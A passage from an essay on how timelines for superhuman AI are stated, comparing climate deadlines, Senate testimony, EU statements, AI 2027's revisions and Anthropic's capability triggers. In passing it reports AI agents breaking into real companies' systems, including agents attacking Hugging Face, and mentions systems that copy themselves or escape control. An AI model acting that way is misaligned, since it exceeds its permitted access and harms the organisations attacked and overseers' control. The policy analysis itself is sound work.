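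In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues criticised the slogan and asked the IPCC to challenge it openly. They argued that the science doesn't show a sudden threshold in 2030, and that if the deadline passes without visible collapse, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. People who believe in the deadline may decide after 2030 that it is too late to act. They also warned that a sense of emergency could make people accept drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, without proper debate.

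Defenders of the deadline reply that 2030 is a milestone on the way to a target governments had already adopted, not a date campaigners invented. They add that a government that promises only to reach net zero by 2050 can leave all the work to its successors. They can also point out that Britain went on to make net zero by 2050 a legal obligation in June 2019, on advice its government had requested in response to the IPCC report, and that millions of people joined the climate strikes that September.

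Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rose to a record in 2024, when the world needed to be well on the way to cutting them by almost half. Nobody knows what emissions would have been without the deadline, and it may have helped to bring about laws whose effects are still to come. But one of the most widely repeated deadlines in science communication led to protests and promises much faster than to cuts, so an exact date evidently isn't enough to make governments do something expensive.

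A similar slogan about AI would be harder to defend. Climate scientists could calculate the emissions cuts needed by 2030 from a temperature target, but nobody can calculate the last safe year to prepare for superhuman AI. A campaigner who turned "5 to 20 years" into "five years to save humanity" would have only the low end of the range as support.

The criticism that deadlines encourage fatalism also applies differently to AI than to climate change. Each tenth of a degree of warming does further damage, so people have good reason to cut emissions after 2030 even if the world has badly missed its target. Loss of control over AI might be irreversible, and nothing done afterwards would help. But until it happened, nobody could tell that the last chance to prevent it had passed, so a missed deadline would be no reason to stop preparing.

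## How governments have used dated and undated warnings

Governments have had eight years to respond to the climate warning of "12 years", but only three and a half to respond to the warnings about superhuman AI. Officials have already quoted several of the AI warnings, though, and they tend to pick the shortest time given. Their later actions often have little to do with that figure.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

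On 25 July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio said that human-level AI could arrive within a few years or a few decades. The short end of that range, about five years, worried him most because governments would need longer than that to prepare. Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI could supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack.

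The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening statement that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might come sooner. He had taken the shortest estimate before him, dropped its upper end and credited it to more than one person. He described the event correctly, which some headline writers did not.

The two scientists' proposals did not depend on a particular year. Bengio wanted national and international rules, more safety research and work on defences against AI that escapes control. Russell wanted people to have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. He also wanted AI systems to have an off switch, which operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

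In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short outline of a law that would require makers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Congress didn't pass it. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but the hearing contributed little to that order. The White House was already working on AI policy and had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies four days before the witnesses spoke. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

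The forecast Blumenthal quoted was close, since Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against weapons of mass destruction 22 months after the hearing. By then the order and its modest reporting rule were no longer in force, even though the short-term forecast was coming true.

### Von der Leyen's two warnings

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used both an undated warning and a point date. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted the one-sentence statement, signed that May by Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no date for the risk. In the same speech, she proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the IPCC, and offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. The United Nations created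 a scientific panel on AI in 2025, though many others had also asked for one.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave a specific date at a conference on the EU budget in May 2025. When the Union negotiated its current budget, she recalled, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and now it expected this "already next year" (The National, 2025). She used the date to argue for a budget that could respond quickly to surprises, and attached no safety measure to it.

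On 10 November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a letter asking the European Commission President to withdraw her statement about AI. At that point, 73 scientists had signed it (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They also asked her to check companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). According to the letter, the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that the forecast in her statement was based on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang (letter reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

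The Commission had therefore explained itself before the letter, but only because somebody had pressed it to. The explanation did not satisfy the critics. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) wrote in *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* that the letter had more than 200 signatures. They still called the claims unscientific and said the Commission's president should retract them.

The scientists had good reason to complain about her sources, all three of whom profit when governments believe that AI is advancing fast. One of them, Huang, told Hinton in 2026 that there had been enough predictions. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If her remark was based on that essay, she turned the early end of an open range into the expected date. Even so, later events have supported the speech more than the letter. Stan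 reports that by September 2026 AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it, and "approach human reasoning" is loose enough to cover that.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that the same speculation shaped the Commission's AI Continent plan, a programme to expand European computing power. The plan appeared in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the remark can't have caused it. Both probably came from a belief already common in the Commission that Europe was about to miss out on something large.

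Nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed to relax parts of its AI law. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the final version delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, and the rules for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place. Von der Leyen had expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but her Commission moved a large part of its safeguards from 2026 to the end of 2027. Officials who expect such AI soon may conclude that they should build faster.

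### Two reports that name no year

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and chose Bengio to lead it. He had already stated his own range publicly, but the reports don't adopt it. Around a hundred experts contribute to each edition, which is meant to summarise evidence without recommending policies.

The first full edition, in January 2025, reported to officials that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that opinions varied greatly on the chance of losing control of AI within the next several years. The February 2026 edition described three paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. It also extrapolated one trend and concluded that by 2030 AI might complete software tasks that take people several days.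 That estimate looked cautious by September 2026, when the "intelligence explosion" paper gave mid-2028 as the date for AI to complete months-long research projects.

This is an honest way to report disagreement, and an official could use the three paths to test a plan. But a minister who wants to wait can point to a credible path on which waiting is fine. At a summit in Paris two weeks after the first edition, about 60 countries signed a declaration on AI that contained little about loss of control. Britain and the United States declined to sign it, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The summit in New Delhi after the second edition produced voluntary commitments.

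It would be unfair to blame the report's lack of dates. Trump had returned to office nine days before the first edition appeared, and Vance's complaint was not that it gave no year.

### Washington and Dublin in 2026

On 16 September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators at a closed meeting in the Capitol. HuffPost Greece (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying that "a year maybe" was left to set limits. Three weeks later he said one or two years. According to Huxiu, he told his interviewer that the meeting had left him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who chose to attend cared more about AI risk than Congress as a whole does. He liked one idea from the meeting, a rule like the one for medicines, which would require a company to prove a product safe before selling it. The two federal executive actions of that summer took a different approach. Brookings describes them as voluntary,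 focused on security and meant to speed adoption. Congress was unlikely to pass a bill in the 11 weeks since the briefing, however alarmed the senators were.

The EU's heads of government met in Dublin on 13 November for their first discussion devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had given his reasons ten days earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) quotes his invitation, which refers to "the rapid pace of AI development", and lists competitiveness, dependence on foreign technology and international rules as the subjects. Costa gave his reasons six days before Paul Christiano began the lectures that included his three-year warning, so Christiano's figure can't have prompted the meeting.

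Hinton joined the session on AI's effects on society. EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026), which draws on the leaders' official summary, mentions safety, security and trust but no forecast. Kalaycı (2026), in *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir*, reports that Hinton publicly recalled his own figure of 10 years. Hinton asked that companies show an independent body that advanced models are safe before anyone uses them.

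The leaders did not take up that request. They called for more investment and closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Von der Leyen expected about €30 billion for seven very large computing centres, and estimated that Europe's wider technological independence would need at least €500 billion. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and promised the leaders would discuss AI again in February 2027.

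Kalaycı gives the date as 5 February, 12 weeks after Dublin. Twelve weeks is about 1% of the time available to someone planning around 20 years, but nearly half of the six months after which Christiano already saw meaningful risk. Nothing in the leaders' timetable suggests they were planning around six months.

The Dublin meeting was poorly suited to making a decision in any case. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the format as being for open discussion and strategic reflection. A dispute over who should represent Europe in the Ukraine peace talks also competed for the leaders' attention. Euronews published *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit* (2026) before the session began.

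An official response to the September paper is hard to find. The closest is a joint declaration at the UN General Assembly calling for greater oversight of advanced models. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) reports that the Irish prime minister endorsed the declaration, but that was on 22 September, six days before the paper came out. The Dublin meeting took place after the paper's release, and Hinton, one of the paper's authors, attended. The leaders there may well have discussed its argument, but their announcements did not include the preparations called for in the paper.

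### Whether nearer dates brought more action

The table lists the nearest figure first. The last column counts only steps meant to make AI safer, so it excludes spending on computing power, which could just as easily bring the danger closer.

| Timing that officials quoted or heard | Occasion | Safety measures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Next year" | Von der Leyen, May 2025 | None linked to the date; high-risk duties deferred |
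| "A year maybe" | Hinton at the Capitol, September 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Two years, from a range of two to three | Senate hearing, July 2023 | Licensing outline, not passed; reporting order, revoked in 2025 |
| Within 10 years | Hinton around the Dublin meeting, November 2026 | A further discussion in February 2027 |
| Three paths to 2030 | Safety report, February 2026 | Voluntary commitments |
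| No date | Safety report, January 2025 | Paris declaration, without Britain and the United States |
| No date | Extinction statement, quoted September 2023 | Proposal for a global panel; UN panel in 2025 |

Government action does not increase towards the top of the table. The only binding safety measure listed is Biden's 2023 order, issued when the best-known forecast was still 5 to 20 years. By 2026 the forecasts were much shorter and American policy was voluntary. Von der Leyen's case is enough to refute the idea that a near, exact date reliably produces safeguards. These cases do not show that ranges or undated warnings work better, because ChatGPT was new in 2023 and a different president was in the White House, and those differences may also explain why the order was issued then.

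Where officials did become more worried in 2026, break-ins by AI agents at real companies were a more obvious reason than any forecast. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). A co-founder of Google DeepMind called the incidents "early warning shots" in the same report. Stanciuc also places the leaders' meeting in the context of a year of such incidents, and adds that safety had suddenly become everyone's concern. Stan reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That is a more drastic step than any government's in the table.

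Russell had described almost this event to the Senate three years earlier, when he asked for a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers. His warning had no date. A date might have made senators listen in 2023, but it would very likely have moved them less than the break-ins did.

Rivalry with the United States and China explains the Dublin agenda at least as well as fear does, and most of the money went to competing with those countries.

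These cases don't isolate the effect of a warning's wording, because other things changed too. Faster progress in AI leads scientists to shorten their forecasts, and it also produces more capable agents, more incidents and more anxious voters. Short dates and government action would therefore tend to appear together even if no official had read a forecast. Officials also choose what to quote. Blumenthal already wanted a law and von der Leyen a flexible budget, and each found a figure that supported their case. At the Senate hearing, the same people heard Bengio's wide range and Amodei's narrow one on the same afternoon, so nobody can say which one persuaded them.

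Researchers could test the effect of dates more cleanly by giving many legislators or civil servants the same briefing, with "5 to 20 years", a single year or no date assigned at random. They would then record how much each person proposed to spend and when. This would measure intentions rather than laws, but it would hold the speaker, the danger and the week's news constant.

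## Other ways to state the timing

Blumenthal and von der Leyen each turned loose forecasts into a single near date without saying how likely that date was. Scientists have at least four alternatives to a bare range: they can give a probability for each of several years, name one date and revise it in public, tie the warning to what AI can do instead of to a date, or leave the timing out.

### Probabilities by year

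A forecaster could replace the range "5 to 20 years" with the chances that superhuman AI will have arrived by 2028, by 2033 and by 2043. The figures in the table come from the two lognormal curves used earlier, which start in mid-2023.

| Forecast | By mid-2028 | By mid-2033 | By mid-2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage (Bengio's figure) | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 50% coverage (Hinton's figure of December 2023) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
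| 50% coverage, revised in December 2026 if there has been no arrival | 11% | 41% | 70% |

Neither man published such figures, and Hinton seems to have thought that if his range was wrong, the date would most likely be after 2043. But a minister deciding what to have ready by 2028 needs only the first column, where the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

Because this kind of forecast uses fixed years, a scientist can't let the dates move forward as time passes, and has to raise, lower or defend each figure. The last row accounts only for the passage of time. Progress in 2026 was a strong reason to raise the first figure instead, and a scientist who had published such a table would have had to choose between the two changes.

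According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's view in 2021 was roughly that transformative AI had a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In July 2022, after AI had done much better on two tests than he expected, he raised the 2036 figure to about 20% and moved the 50% date to about 2050, though he still thought a late arrival quite possible.

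A forecaster who does this can be penalized for error sooner, though less severely. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. If superhuman AI has not arrived by mid-2028, a forecast of 2.5% scores 0.0006 and one of 25% scores 0.06, both very good. If it has arrived, they score 0.95 and 0.56. These forecasts can first be scored in 2028, fifteen years before anyone could show that Bengio's range had ended too soon.

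Three probabilities are harder to remember than a range of years, and a headline writer would probably keep only one. But a single probability such as "50% by 2033" is a complete forecast, whereas "as little as five years" gives only the low end of a range. The forecaster would still have to define superhuman AI.

### One date, revised in public

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. They wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that they had tried to be concrete even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures.

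The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and that the team had kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change".

The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. On the 50% curve for "5 to 20 years", the most likely twelve months run from mid-2026 to mid-2027. That is more than six years before the median, and the event has only about a 7% chance of happening in those twelve months. A reader who mistakes the most likely year for the expected one will think the forecaster is much bolder than they are.

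The authors then kept changing their dates. The table gives medians where they stated them.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
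| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. By then, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already shortened the timelines in the spring. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened them slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

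The large change came in November, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

Journalists covered the longer timeline badly. The Irish Examiner gave 2034 as the new forecast for superintelligence, under a headline about an expert who "delays timeline". The AI Futures Project replied that such articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model, and had attributed to Kokotajlo results that used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved by less than three years.

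*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic review from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, had predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because they would confuse the mode with the median. The reviewer wished the scenario's authors had made this point more visibly, but they didn't add a note to its opening page until November 2025.

Specialist critics treated the authors more generously than headline writers did. The blogger titotal attacked the mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, but praised the authors' openness to criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, remarked that people attract such careful criticism by posting a long wrong answer. Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors and promised several changes. In July 2025 he extended his median forecast by two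 years, partly because of corrections to the model.

Even people who share the authors' worries had mixed reactions to the shortening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought it went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He feared that some people were overreacting, and complained that much of the change in their estimates should have come months earlier.

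A named year therefore exposes its authors to more ridicule than a range does, and they can't easily withdraw it once it is in the title. They may also get undeserved credit. If superintelligence arrives in late 2027, *AI 2027* will look prophetic, although in January 2026 both men's medians for AGI were in the 2030s or at most a month earlier. But each revision has a date and usually a reason, whereas Hinton gave no reason for returning to "5 to 20" in August 2025.

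Kokotajlo still had access to officials after he had both lengthened and shortened his forecasts. The AI Futures Project lists his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Planning around his forecasts would have been difficult, though. A department that relied on his January median had almost five years to prepare for AGI, and by November he and his colleagues thought it might well have only one year. Mowshowitz's advice suits such a department better than any single date. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.

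### Triggers tied to capability

An *if-then commitment* names a capability and the safeguards that must follow once AI has it, so nobody has to know the year in advance. In their 2024 *Science* paper, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and their co-authors recommended that governments adopt similar rules, which would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

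Anthropic has used such commitments since 2023. One threshold in an earlier version of its policy was AI that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically accelerate the growth of AI's capabilities. Once a model crossed that threshold, the company had to have at least enough security to stop anyone short of a state from stealing the model.

The current threshold, set in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is harder to reach. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. In that case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must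 be likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

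This trigger also rests on a forecast, though it replaces Anthropic's public guess about a year with one about the rate of progress. A forecast is reasonable here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, and a company that waited for them would act late. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

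It is also hard to tell from past data whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. METR's November estimate of a doubling was uncertain enough that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

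The measures tied to the "if" matter as much. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not steal the models and cause a catastrophe. It will not commit to meeting that standard alone, because it thinks less careful competitors would then set the pace.

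A scientist who recommends a trigger for action runs little risk of getting the date wrong, because a trigger has no date attached. It also gives officials a clearer instruction than any range of years, provided they can check whether AI has reached the trigger. At present they depend on the companies for that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and proposes that the company publish regular measurements and give independent evaluators access.

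Triggers also give little notice. If a safeguard takes six years to build, the trigger has to be reached at least six years before the danger, and choosing a capability that comes that early requires forecasting dates. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Anthropic's threshold may have given about a year's notice. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible.

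### No date at all

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that von der Leyen later quoted. It ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said he had kept it short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could all sign.

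Russell and Hinton would have had trouble agreeing on a year, since Russell had written of eighty years in 2019 and Hinton's new range began at five. An open letter in March 2023 had been more specific, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It gathered far more signatures, but Hinton and the three company heads did not sign it. The pause probably put them off more than any date would have, so the comparison shows that being specific can lose prominent signatories, but not how many a date would lose.

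The sentence gives no date, so the passing of time can't prove it wrong, and it shows how important its signers consider the danger. But officials still have to guess how likely the danger is, how soon it could come and what to do first. The comparison with pandemics is of limited help, because governments can use centuries of outbreaks to estimate how often pandemics occur, and they have no similar record for superhuman AI.

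If independent scientists don't estimate the timing, officials will often take an estimate from someone with more to gain. In her budget speech in 2025, for example, von der Leyen relied on company heads for the year she gave.

### The charge of false exactness

People who distrust forecasts of superhuman AI object most to the percentages. A figure such as "25% by 2028" looks like a measurement but may be only a considered hunch. Huang attacked Hinton's 10% to 20% on much the same grounds.

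A forecast by the AI Futures Project supports the objectors, because it was badly misleading even though it came from a model with equations and carefully chosen inputs. In August 2026, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Less than three months later, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report implied a factor of 1.7.

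But the authors could see how far off their model was because they had published a number. If they had written only that such a speed-up was "very unlikely", they could have called November a mild surprise. Instead, they told readers that the model had gone wrong and gave several possible reasons.

A forecaster who avoids numbers makes the same judgement but doesn't state it. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out how likely the company thought this was. Readers had to infer the probability from statements such as "we expect", which sounded like more than 50%, and from others that did not.

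Rough numbers avoid most of the objection that figures look like measurements. A scientist can say "about one in four", explain that it is a judgement, and add what would change it. The AI Futures Project put the chance of AI beating top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. That range doesn't look like a measurement, but it gives an official far more information than "may well".

The timing of Anthropic's threshold depends on the same verb, "expect". If it means a probability just above 50%, the safeguards will start much sooner than if it means 90%. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by adding a percentage to its policy.
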